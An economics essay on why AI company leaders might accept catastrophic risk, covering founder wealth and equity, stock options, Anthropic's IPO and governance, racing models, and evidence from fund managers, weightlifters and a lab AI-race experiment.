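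Even the largest AI companies could cause more harm than they could pay for. US government agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so a disaster that killed a million Americans would cost $10 trillion, more than any frontier AI company is worth. The founder's survival stake would add little deterrence, because if the disaster killed a million of the world's eight billion people at random, the founder's chance of dying would be 1 in 8,000. The threat of lawsuits discourages small accidents, and fear of death discourages risking extinction, but many possible disasters are too large for a company to pay for and too small to put its founder in much danger.

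There would be no courts after extinction, so the founder's fear of dying has to serve as the deterrent that the law provides for smaller harms.

### One life and eight billion

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the official $10 million figure to show how much people should be willing to pay for safety. At that value, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the average American's share of a year's national output, about $85,000. The figure makes sense only for small risks, because hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

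At the official figure of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction would be worth $34 trillion to all 340 million Americans together. A founder who valued their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure, would pay $100 million to avoid the same risk.

Suppose a delay would cost an AI company $1 billion and lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The delay would be worth $340 billion to Americans as a group. A selfish founder who owns 1.4% of the company would lose $14 million and gain personal safety they value at $1 million. They would need the delay to lower the risk by at least 14 in 10,000 to accept it, but the public would gain even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 3 million. So even a selfish founder with a very strong wish to live would reject most of the precautions that everyone else should want.

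Jones estimates how much society should spend on safety. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, which spending can at most halve. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national output a year, even counting only the lives of people already alive. He notes for comparison that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to Covid-19, which carried a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. However, nobody knows how well safety spending would work, and in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, the best level in his model is zero.

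The eight billion other lives at stake don't by themselves make founders willing to accept a much higher risk than the public would. In Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction, the size of the population cancels out because every person runs the same risk and receives the same benefit. The same is true in Häggström's taxi example, where a selfish driver would make the choice that the passengers want. Their interests would differ if somebody offered the driver $1 million for arriving early.

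How much risk is acceptable to each person depends on how much they gain compared with what they could lose. A founder's threshold is higher than the public's if winning improves the founder's life by a larger proportion than it improves everyone else's. It is not obvious that winning would do so for a founder who is already very rich.

### Why convex pay can make people more careful

Many companies pay their staff partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The holder profits from the difference if the share price rises above that level, but loses nothing more if it falls below. This convex payoff seems to encourage risk-taking.

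Combining a large potential reward with a capped personal loss does not always make people take more risk. The financial economist Stephen Ross showed in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that no pay scheme makes every risk-averse person bolder, and that some stock options make a cautious person more cautious.

A hypothetical manager with risk aversion of γ = 2 has no other wealth and runs a company worth $100 million. The manager's pay could be 5% of the company or options that pay 10% of its value above $50 million. Both are worth $5 million if nothing changes. The manager can start a project that is equally likely to leave the company worth $80 million or $140 million.

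| Pay | If the project fails | If it succeeds | Average | Certain sum the manager values equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company | $4 million | $7 million | $5.5 million | $5.1 million |
| Options above $50 million | $3 million | $9 million | $6 million | $4.5 million |

The manager with shares starts the project because doing so is worth slightly more to them than the $5 million they already have. The manager with options turns it down, even though the options would pay more on average. Options double this manager's gains and losses when the company's value changes, which a risk-averse person dislikes. The protection against losses doesn't help here, because the company's value won't fall below $50 million in either case. If the options paid only for value above $100 million, they would be worth nothing today, and the manager would have a strong reason to gamble.

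Options encourage risk most when they are nearly worthless. Anthropic's once were, but they are now extremely valuable. Its staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average purchase price of $2.91 when the company listed its shares at $83 in November 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). If the share price halved, the average option would lose 52% of its value, so these options now behave almost exactly like shares and their owners have a lot to lose.

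Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 2.2 million options in a holding of roughly 240 million shares, so options make up less than 1% of it. Their pay was most skewed toward gains in 2021, when they had little to lose financially and might gain billions. That helps explain why someone would found an AI company, but it does less to explain why they would take risks with one that has already succeeded.

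Anthropic's obligations could bring back some of the convexity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. If the business collapsed, its suppliers would probably bear part of the loss, as the lenders did in the first example, and how much would depend on which contracts Anthropic could cancel. But the company is valued at more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders still have a lot to lose.

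### What are more billions worth?

Limited liability also doesn't protect a founder against death. After a bankruptcy, a founder keeps their savings and can start another company, but a founder who dies in a catastrophe loses everything, including money made years before. That loss is capped at one life only from society's point of view, since for the founder it is the largest loss possible.

Jones's utility curves can show how much risk of death extra money would justify. Here, c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the average American's, and death has a value of 0. With γ = 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c). With γ = 2, it is worth 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7. The highest acceptable risk is the gain in value from winning divided by the value after winning.

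Each Anthropic co-founder sold shares worth about $280 million in the listing. Someone who spends 4% of that each year consumes about 280 times as much as the average American, whose annual consumption Jones puts at $40,000. Adding a $20 billion stake raises the multiple to about 20,300. The table's figures are before tax and hold only if winning changes a person's consumption but not the length of their life.

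| Gain | Highest acceptable risk of death, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk of death, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average American's consumption rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Founder with $280 million gains $20 billion | 27% | 0.05% |
| The same founder gives away 80% of the $20 billion | 19% | 0.05% |
| Founder with $20.3 billion doubles it | 4.2% | 0.0004% |

With the more curved utility, someone who already has $280 million would accept at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of death to gain $20 billion. That is about half the risk a private pilot takes by flying 50 hours a year. Someone with $20.3 billion would accept a risk of less than 1 in 280,000 to double that fortune.

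With the flatter curve, by contrast, a founder with γ = 1 would accept a 27% chance of death for the $20 billion, so money could explain a great deal if AI leaders had such tastes. Jones finds curves this flat unappealing because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Economists mostly use higher values of γ to describe ordinary people, but AI founders may differ. The claim that large rewards make founders reckless therefore depends partly on whether founding an AI company selects for people who keep valuing additional wealth, since most people would not take a serious risk of dying for a fortune that large.

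Even at γ = 2, a founder who wrongly estimated the risk of death at 1 in 10,000 would accept that risk for the $20 billion.

### What the leaders own

After Anthropic's listing, each co-founder owned between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the price on 20 November (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By 4 December the share price was about 45% above the $83 offer, which would put each stake at nearly $29 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates that each co-founder has about 1.4% of the company and that together they own roughly 10%.

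All seven have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes, though the pledges are not legally binding. A co-founder who keeps the promise at the November price would give away $16 billion and still have $4 billion. As the table shows, the donation makes little difference to a founder with γ = 2, who gets almost no extra utility from the last $16 billion.

The pledge might even make a founder bolder. A person can't enjoy a second $10 billion nearly as much as the first, but a charity can use it to help twice as many people. A founder who thinks as a donor may therefore value extra money at close to its full amount, much as Sam Bankman-Fried valued extra Earths. Thinking this way makes financial gambles more attractive, but not necessarily gambles with extinction, because a donor would also count the deaths of everyone the money was supposed to help.

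Giving away the money would not reduce the founders' control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single "Class F" share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the shareholders' votes and no right to profit. New shares can't dilute it, and the founders would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their stock. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

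The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The trust's single share carries no economic rights, so it could in principle resist a founder who was gambling for money. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good general governance body, but not one designed for AI safety.

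Jensen and Meckling's analysis suggests that founders who control a company but own little of it can pursue goals besides profit while losing little of their own money. When a decision lowers the company's value by $1 billion, each co-founder loses $14 million and other people lose almost all the rest. Founders can chase glory at the shareholders' expense, or delay a dangerous model, and the shareholders can't vote them out for it. The Class F share therefore makes the founders' own motives matter more, whether they are good or bad.

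Sam Altman, by contrast, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and in October 2026 he explained to Vanity Fair why he still had none. If OpenAI's share price drops, he said, "then it falls", as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. A month earlier, he had put OpenAI's stock market listing on hold and said that the company wanted to deal with safety and alignment first, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). Delaying the listing removes some pressure from public shareholders, but it does not in itself delay any model.

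Altman is rich from other investments, some in companies that do business with OpenAI, so OpenAI's success could still benefit him. But he has no direct stake like Amodei's or Greg Brockman's.

Elon Musk has the most convex pay of any AI leader, though it comes from his car company, Tesla. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a package that could give him shares worth about $1 trillion over ten years. He gets nothing unless Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion, and he gets the full amount only if it reaches $8.5 trillion and Tesla meets other targets, such as delivering a million humanoid robots. He owes nothing under the package if Tesla does badly. But he already owned more than a tenth of Tesla, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at the time, so halving its value would have cost him tens of billions of dollars. Ross's result applies here too, because the appeal of a gamble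 depends on how it affects all of a person's wealth, not just the bonus.

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta and controls a majority of its votes. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind as an employee of Google. The five leaders range from a salaried employee and a chief executive without equity to a man who could receive a trillion-dollar bonus, yet all five are building frontier AI. If money were their main reason for going ahead, we would expect Altman and Hassabis to be visibly more reluctant than Musk and Zuckerberg. Five people are too few for a real test, and each is under pressure from the others' companies, but the comparison makes it unlikely that personal wealth is what keeps all of them going.

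### Can control, fame or the mission supply the missing prize?

A 10% risk of death is acceptable only if winning raises the value of a leader's life from 100 to at least 111. For the founder with $280 million and γ = 2, another $20 billion raises it to just 100.05, so something other than money would have to supply more than 99% of the required gain.

Control is a plausible candidate, because the founders of AI companies have often fought over it. In October 2025, before the vote on his pay, Musk told investors that he wanted enough votes to keep a strong influence over the "robot army" Tesla might build, and that he worried about being ousted. Unlike consumption, control of the most powerful technology can't be shared by everyone, so being second may feel like losing. That raises the value of winning and lowers the value of not building, both of which raise the threshold.

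A place in history is a weaker reason to risk extinction than to risk only one's own life. People have risked their lives for fame, but they expected someone to remember them, and extinction would leave no one to do so. A leader who cares about being remembered should therefore count extinction as worse than an ordinary death, which lowers the threshold for acceptable risk.

A longer life is harder to dismiss as a reward. Altman evidently values the idea, since he has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. In Jones's results, longer lives raised the acceptable risk far more than extra consumption did, and the value of a longer life doesn't fall as a person gets richer. But the leader doesn't have to build the AI to benefit, since a cure developed by a rival would work just as well.

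The mission of making AI go well for humanity may offer the largest reward, and pursuing it could weaken the restraint that comes from being rich and wanting to live. At γ = 2, a selfish founder with $20.3 billion has almost nothing to gain from more growth. The average American would accept a 13% risk for a tenfold increase in consumption, and people in poor countries might accept more because they have more to gain. A founder who adopted the public's interests could therefore accept a much higher risk than a selfish one.

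Concern for future generations can shift the decision in either direction. Jones considers a society with γ = 2 and an AI that brings infinite consumption, then varies how much weight people give to the distant future.

| Weight on the future | Highest acceptable extinction risk if lives stay the same length | If life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.1% | 30% |
| Higher | 3.1% | 91% |

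If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction would eliminate all future generations. If AI also lengthens lives, each of those generations would benefit, and the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Two leaders who care equally about humanity's future could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if only one of them expects AI to lengthen lives.

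The 91% figure needs caution because Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which he notes many people would reject. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. A leader devoted to the mission would often do better to wait, since the long lives and the wealth would still be available later. To justify taking a large risk now, that leader has to believe either that too many people would die during the delay or that someone less careful would go first.

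## Do companies that fall behind take bigger risks?

AI leaders who would prefer to wait may feel that competition prevents them, and this pressure may be strongest on those who are behind. In a *winner-take-all contest*, where the first or best competitor receives most of the reward, a company in second place has little to lose. If falling behind makes companies take bigger risks, a founder with ordinary risk tolerance could act like a risk-seeking one while behind and become cautious again after catching up.

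### Why a wider spread helps the company behind

Suppose two companies are racing to build the best AI model, and only the winner earns anything. Each chooses between a safe plan and a bold plan with the same average result. Results follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for the safe plan and 3 for the bold one. One company is two points behind, so on average it will lose by two points whichever plans they choose. Its chance of winning is

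P = 1 − F(2 / √(a² + b²)),

where a and b are the standard deviations of the two companies' plans and F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Trailing company's chance of winning | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing company plays safe | 7.9% | 26% |
| Trailing company gambles | 26% | 32% |

The trailing company does better with the bold plan, whatever the leader does, because losing by ten points leaves it no worse off than losing by two. It would still prefer the bold plan if that plan lowered its average result by another two points. The leader does better by playing safe, because a wider spread of results gives it more ways to lose its lead. The two companies choose differently even though the example doesn't assume that their founders differ in their tolerance for risk.

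Economists have found the same pattern in longer races. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modelled a race with no fixed end in which each company repeatedly chooses between a research method with steady results and one with variable results. He worked out conditions under which the leader picks the steady method and the laggard picks the variable one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, found that patient players choose the safe option when far enough ahead and the risky one when far enough behind.

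A trailing company can also take a risk by choosing a different research approach from the leader's. Suppose the leader's approach has a 60% chance of working. A rival that copies it will succeed or fail along with the leader, and so stay behind. If the rival instead tries an unrelated approach with only a 30% chance of working, it overtakes the leader when its own approach works and the leader's fails, which happens 12% of the time. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) showed that laggards therefore choose less promising approaches, and that leaders tend to pull further ahead as a result.

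A bold plan doesn't have to be dangerous in any of these models. A company that bets on an odd research idea risks only its investors' money. Skipping safety tests is different because it mainly makes a company faster. This raises the average result as well as the risk, so it can tempt the leading company too.

### When the gamble could kill the gambler

A trailing founder still has something to lose if the bold plan could kill everyone. On the scale used earlier, death is worth 0 and a life without winning is worth 100. If winning is worth 105, the founder averages 100.4 with the safe plan and 101.3 with the bold plan, before counting any added risk of death. The founder should refuse the bold plan if that added risk is above 0.9%. If winning is worth 150, the limit is 8.2%.

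These limits are far below the 4.8% and 33% that the same founders would accept for a certain win, because gambling raises the chance of winning by only 18 percentage points. A founder who dreads losing would accept more risk. If losing is worth only 80, because it would end a career or hand the future to a hated rival, the limit for a prize of 105 rises from 0.9% to 5.3%. Elon Musk's 2016 emails about DeepMind suggest that some founders feel this way.

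The founder in the lead should accept no extra risk of death for the bold plan, because that plan lowers the leader's chance of winning. So in a race between two companies, the survival stake and the wish to win are both reasons for the leader to be careful. This calculation leaves out the danger that the rival's model poses to every company in the race.

### A crowded race changes the leader's choice

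Frontier AI has more than two competitors. If a leader has four rivals and all of them gamble, it has to beat the luckiest of the four to stay ahead.

| Leader's position | Chance of winning by playing safe | Chance of winning by gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Two points ahead of one rival | 74% | 68% |
| Two points ahead of four rivals | 33% | 39% |
| Four points ahead of four rivals | 66% | 60% |

With four rivals, a two-point lead is no longer worth protecting, so the leader should gamble like everyone else. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton proved a general version of this result in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024). With three or more contestants, everyone starts by taking as much risk as possible. In the final stage the leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough, and the others keep gambling. On this theory, when a race is crowded and leads are small, the leader takes risks as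 well as the companies behind it.

### Fund managers at mid-year

Economists can test these ideas on mutual funds. Investors pour money into the best performers of the calendar year but don't withdraw much from the worst, so a fund gains more from a top finish than it loses from a poor one (a convex payoff). Managers' bonuses can work in the same way. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in strategy+business, describes a typical scheme that pays a bonus of 100% of salary to managers ranked in the top quarter, 50% to those in the next quarter, and nothing to those in the bottom half.

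*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds in the years up to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility over the rest of the year more than winning funds did. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to rankings.

Later research made this result much less certain. The original study estimated volatility from monthly returns. When *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily returns, which measure volatility far more precisely, the effect disappeared. *Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2012) showed that sorting funds by first-half performance also sorts them by how much risk they took. Funds with unusually high or low risk tend to move back towards normal, which can look like a reaction to winning or losing. After correcting for this,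 Schwarz again found that losing managers increased their risk.

Chen and colleagues used daily data from 1999 to 2022 to compare leading and trailing funds with those in the middle. The leaders cut their annual volatility by 0.421 percentage points in the second half of the year, and the trailing funds cut theirs by 0.337 points. Leaders with the largest leads cut risk the most, as the theory predicts, but the theory also predicts that trailing funds will increase risk.

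Chen and colleagues suggest that managers of failing funds fear dismissal. If so, the usual story leaves out that those who fall behind can still lose their jobs. Not every AI founder has that worry. Meta's other shareholders, for example, can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg and dismiss him for a failed gamble.

### Weightlifters who are far behind

Volatility is an imperfect sign of how much risk a manager intended to take. Intentions are easier to see in weightlifting, because lifters declare a weight before each attempt. Each lifter gets six attempts, three in each of two types of lift. Only successful lifts count towards the final score, so a heavier weight brings a larger gain if the lift succeeds but a greater chance of getting nothing from the attempt.

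Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed the attempts of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They could compare the same athlete at different moments in a competition, so a tendency for bolder people to rank lower can't explain their results.

Weightlifters attempted heavier weights when they were behind, unless they were far behind. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first place, about half the usual increase between attempts. (The estimated difference is 0.9 kg with a simpler method that doesn't fully account for how earlier attempts affect rank.) The extra weight shrank below sixth place, and athletes below seventeenth took no more risk than the leader.

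The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth. A lifter in second place could still win gold, which brings most of the fame, and one in fourth was just outside the medals, below which the rewards drop sharply. The athletes were therefore probably responding to the prizes, and not just to the frustration of losing.

The two-company example suggests why companies far behind stop gambling. For a company ten points behind, the bold plan raises the chance of winning from practically zero to only 0.08%. If winning is worth 105 and losing is worth 100, its founder should refuse the plan when it adds more than about a 1 in 25,000 risk of death. So the temptation to gamble should be strongest for companies close enough to catch up.

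Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were at least 10% more likely to complete a given lift when ranked sixth than when ranked first, probably because leading put them under pressure. A leader can therefore fail more often while taking less risk, which is a reason not to judge a company's risk-taking by its number of accidents.

Some contests don't show this pattern. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports on professional teams that competed in two stages, with clear incentives and one side starting ahead. The evidence did not support the prediction that the trailing side would take more risk in the final stage.

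### An AI race in the laboratory

An experiment published in July 2026 came closer to the choice that AI companies face than the studies of fund managers and weightlifters, who don't endanger anyone by moving faster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

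In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half and immediately earned slightly more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race, but only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was proportional to the share of a player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

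The table shows the average number of points a player would earn by always making the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

When the maximum risk was 60%, two players who both stayed safe would earn more than twice as much as two who both played unsafe, and neither safe player could gain by switching to always playing unsafe. But a player who expected the rival to play unsafe could expect to earn 27 points by doing the same and only 5 by staying safe. Distrust alone could therefore lead a cautious player to play unsafe.

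Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% of moves were unsafe. So people did play less safely when the risk was very low, but raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had no visible effect.

The rules made small risks very profitable, so players who wanted money had a good reason to be slightly less safe than their opponents at every level of risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move breaks the tie and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

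The researchers had also expected people who liked gambling to play unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how they played. This is evidence against the idea that developers' taste for risk explains dangerous development, though a single choice over small sums is a crude measure of that taste, as the studies of entrepreneurs showed.

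In the main analysis, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe move. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. For example, someone who played unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. The effect was smaller, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had committed to in advance.

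### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The experiment's results are weaker than its title suggests. The researchers examined race position only after their original predictions had failed, and its effect changed with the statistical model. When both players had just played safe, being further behind made an unsafe move more likely, but this was statistically significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again. In a simpler model that combined all these situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

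Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves are 50% faster. The leader in such a race is therefore often ahead because of the risks they took. Comparing leaders with those behind them at a single point in the race could then make leading look like a cause of recklessness, or hide the effect of falling behind.

The experiment also leaves out the shared harm of an AI catastrophe. A player's setback never hurt the other player, and a player who took risks but lost the race suffered no setback. An AI company that neglects safety could kill its rivals and the public even if it finishes last. Participants could lose at most a few pounds, 44% of them came from South Africa, and none had to answer to a board or a regulator. Companies could plausibly copy a rival's unsafe behaviour as the participants did, but the experiment can't show how much fear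 of a shared disaster would deter them.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, which entered the race years after its main rivals, best fits the theory. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's capabilities and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

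It isn't clear that xAI was behind at the time. When it launched Grok 4, it claimed the best score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. A company can be ahead on a test and behind in customers, revenue or reputation, and the theory doesn't specify which of these a company's leaders care about. Leading companies had also been careless about reporting. Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the safety reports meant to accompany them, though they published them eventually.

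Meta is a clearer case of a company trying to catch up. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and that summer it offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. In September, Zuckerberg said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late.

This is a gamble with money, and may be a smaller one than it appears. Buying more computers and hiring better researchers should raise a company's average result, whether or not it makes results more variable. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) shows that a company that is behind will, under some conditions, work harder to catch up without changing how risky its methods are. Companies that aren't behind also spend heavily, as Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power show.

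### Are the leaders more careful?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of safety practices. In it, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI and helped to fund Han's work on the race experiment, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

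On a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta scored 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The panel saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

This fits the idea that trailing companies take less care, but the three companies at the top can also afford more safety researchers and have had more time to write policies, which could also explain their higher grades. Much of the index measures what a company publishes, so a small company with a weak model can get an F without endangering many people.

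The changes over time are more informative. Both xAI and Meta were trying to catch up, but between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Meta improved during its most expensive effort to overtake its rivals, which suggests that falling behind does not reliably make companies careless.

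Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern well either. It started six years after OpenAI, so a theory based only on position in the race would have predicted carelessness. Who founded the company and why seem to have mattered more, which somewhat supports the view that the choice of leaders makes a difference.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

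The model with several rivals allows for this retreat, because a small lead over many competitors isn't worth protecting. xAI's claim to the top score barely two years after its founding suggests that leads in this industry can be small. A two-company model would not predict the retreat, since a leader with one rival should protect its position. The retreat also resembles the clearest pattern in the laboratory race, where people responded more consistently to what their rival did than to whether they were ahead or behind.

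## Does it matter who leads if every company faces the same race?

If AI companies match their rivals' carelessness, replacing a bold leader with a cautious one might change very little, because the new leader would face the same rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race experiment gives this view some support, since participants' willingness to gamble did not predict who played unsafely. In some economic models of the AI race, even very cautious leaders end up taking large risks, but in another, the boldest leader determines how much risk everyone takes.

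### The threshold when others are already building

So far, the acceptable risk threshold has treated the leader as the only person who could build the technology. Suppose instead that other companies already create a risk q of catastrophe, and that joining them would add d. Death is again worth 0. Staying out leads to a life worth S, and joining raises that to S + g, provided that everyone survives. On average, staying out is worth (1 − q)S and joining is worth (1 − q − d)(S + g), so joining pays when

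d < (1 − q)g / (S + g).

With S = 100 and g = 5, a person acting alone would accept a risk of at most 4.8%. If others already create a 10% risk, the same person would join if doing so added less than 4.3 percentage points. The total risk could then reach 14.3%, three times what they would accept alone, although their attitude to risk has not changed.

The limit of 4.3 percentage points is 4.8% of the 90% chance of survival that the other companies leave. Rivals therefore don't make the person any more willing to gamble, but they do reduce how much of the danger depends on that person's decision. If nobody else would build the technology, d is the whole danger, but if five companies are building it anyway, d may be only a point or two, or even negative if the newcomer is more careful than the rest.

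Someone whose life would be 50% better after joining would accept up to 30 points of added danger in the same situation. The cautious person and the bold one therefore choose differently only if joining adds between 4.3 and 30 points. Character matters most for decisions that greatly change the danger, such as starting the race or releasing a system far ahead of anyone else's.

Suppose the first company to build would create a 20% risk, which only a bold founder would accept. A second company would then add three percentage points, which is below the cautious founder's limit of 3.8, so the cautious founder joins too. The race began because one founder was bold and grew because of competition, but an outsider might think both founders equally reckless.

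A race can also grow without any bold founders. If each new company adds four percentage points to the total risk and gains the same amount from joining, four people with a threshold of 4.8% will join one after another. The total risk will then be 16%, and a fifth person with the same threshold would be indifferent between joining and staying out.

AI Impacts gave an everyday version of this argument in 2022. In its example, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and believes that relying on such AI systems is gradually taking control away from humanity. Hiring the AI adds so little to the problem that the person isn't willing to pay thousands of dollars more to avoid it. If other people will use the systems anyway, refusing achieves even less. The argument's strength is that it works for people with ordinary values and an ordinary fear of death. It applies less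 well to the head of a frontier AI company, whose decisions could change the total risk by whole percentage points.

Rivals can also make staying out less attractive. If life in a world run by a hated competitor is worth only 90, and joining still leads to 105, the limit rises from 4.3 points to almost 13.

### Trading safety for speed

A company that has joined the race still has to decide how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this decision for n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

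A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster, but the team bears it only if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Gain and cost balance when

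s = μ / (en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table uses μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing how the teams compare makes the race more dangerous here because the strongest team takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so in a close race it takes almost none.

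In this model, two teams with an enmity of 1 accept an even chance of disaster, though neither enjoys risk. Each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, so survival alone has no value to it. Enmity is the only trait of leaders in the model, and halving it removes the danger entirely when two teams know nothing about their capabilities. A leader who could bear to lose would therefore make the race safer. The model leaves out differences in risk tolerance, so it can't show whether those matter too.

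### One bold leader can set the pace

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models company leaders who differ in how much they value winning compared with surviving. Each company chooses an activity level, meaning how few restrictions it puts on its technology. A higher level improves its chance of winning, but a company that reaches an unknown limit kills everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the company with the fewest restrictions.

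A company that is more restrained than a rival can drop to the rival's level of restraint and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. Every company does this, so they all end up at the same level. That level is stable only if no leader wants to drop further. The leader who values winning most is the most tempted to, so that leader's preferences alone decide whether the level is stable.

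In Polborn's numerical example, the danger rises linearly with the activity level. The table applies the example's formula to two companies and shows the probability of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome. The column headings are the leaders' acceptable risk thresholds.

| How much a 10% higher activity level helps | Both leaders have a threshold of 4.8% | One leader has a threshold of 33% |
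|---|---|---|
| It raises the odds of winning by a third | 3.5% | 23% |
| It multiplies the odds of winning by 17 | 27% | 75% |

In the milder contest, replacing the one bold leader with a cautious one cuts the risk from 23% to 3.5%. Replacing the cautious leader would not change the risk, because the bold one would still set it. If several leaders are equally bold, all of them would have to be replaced to lower the risk.

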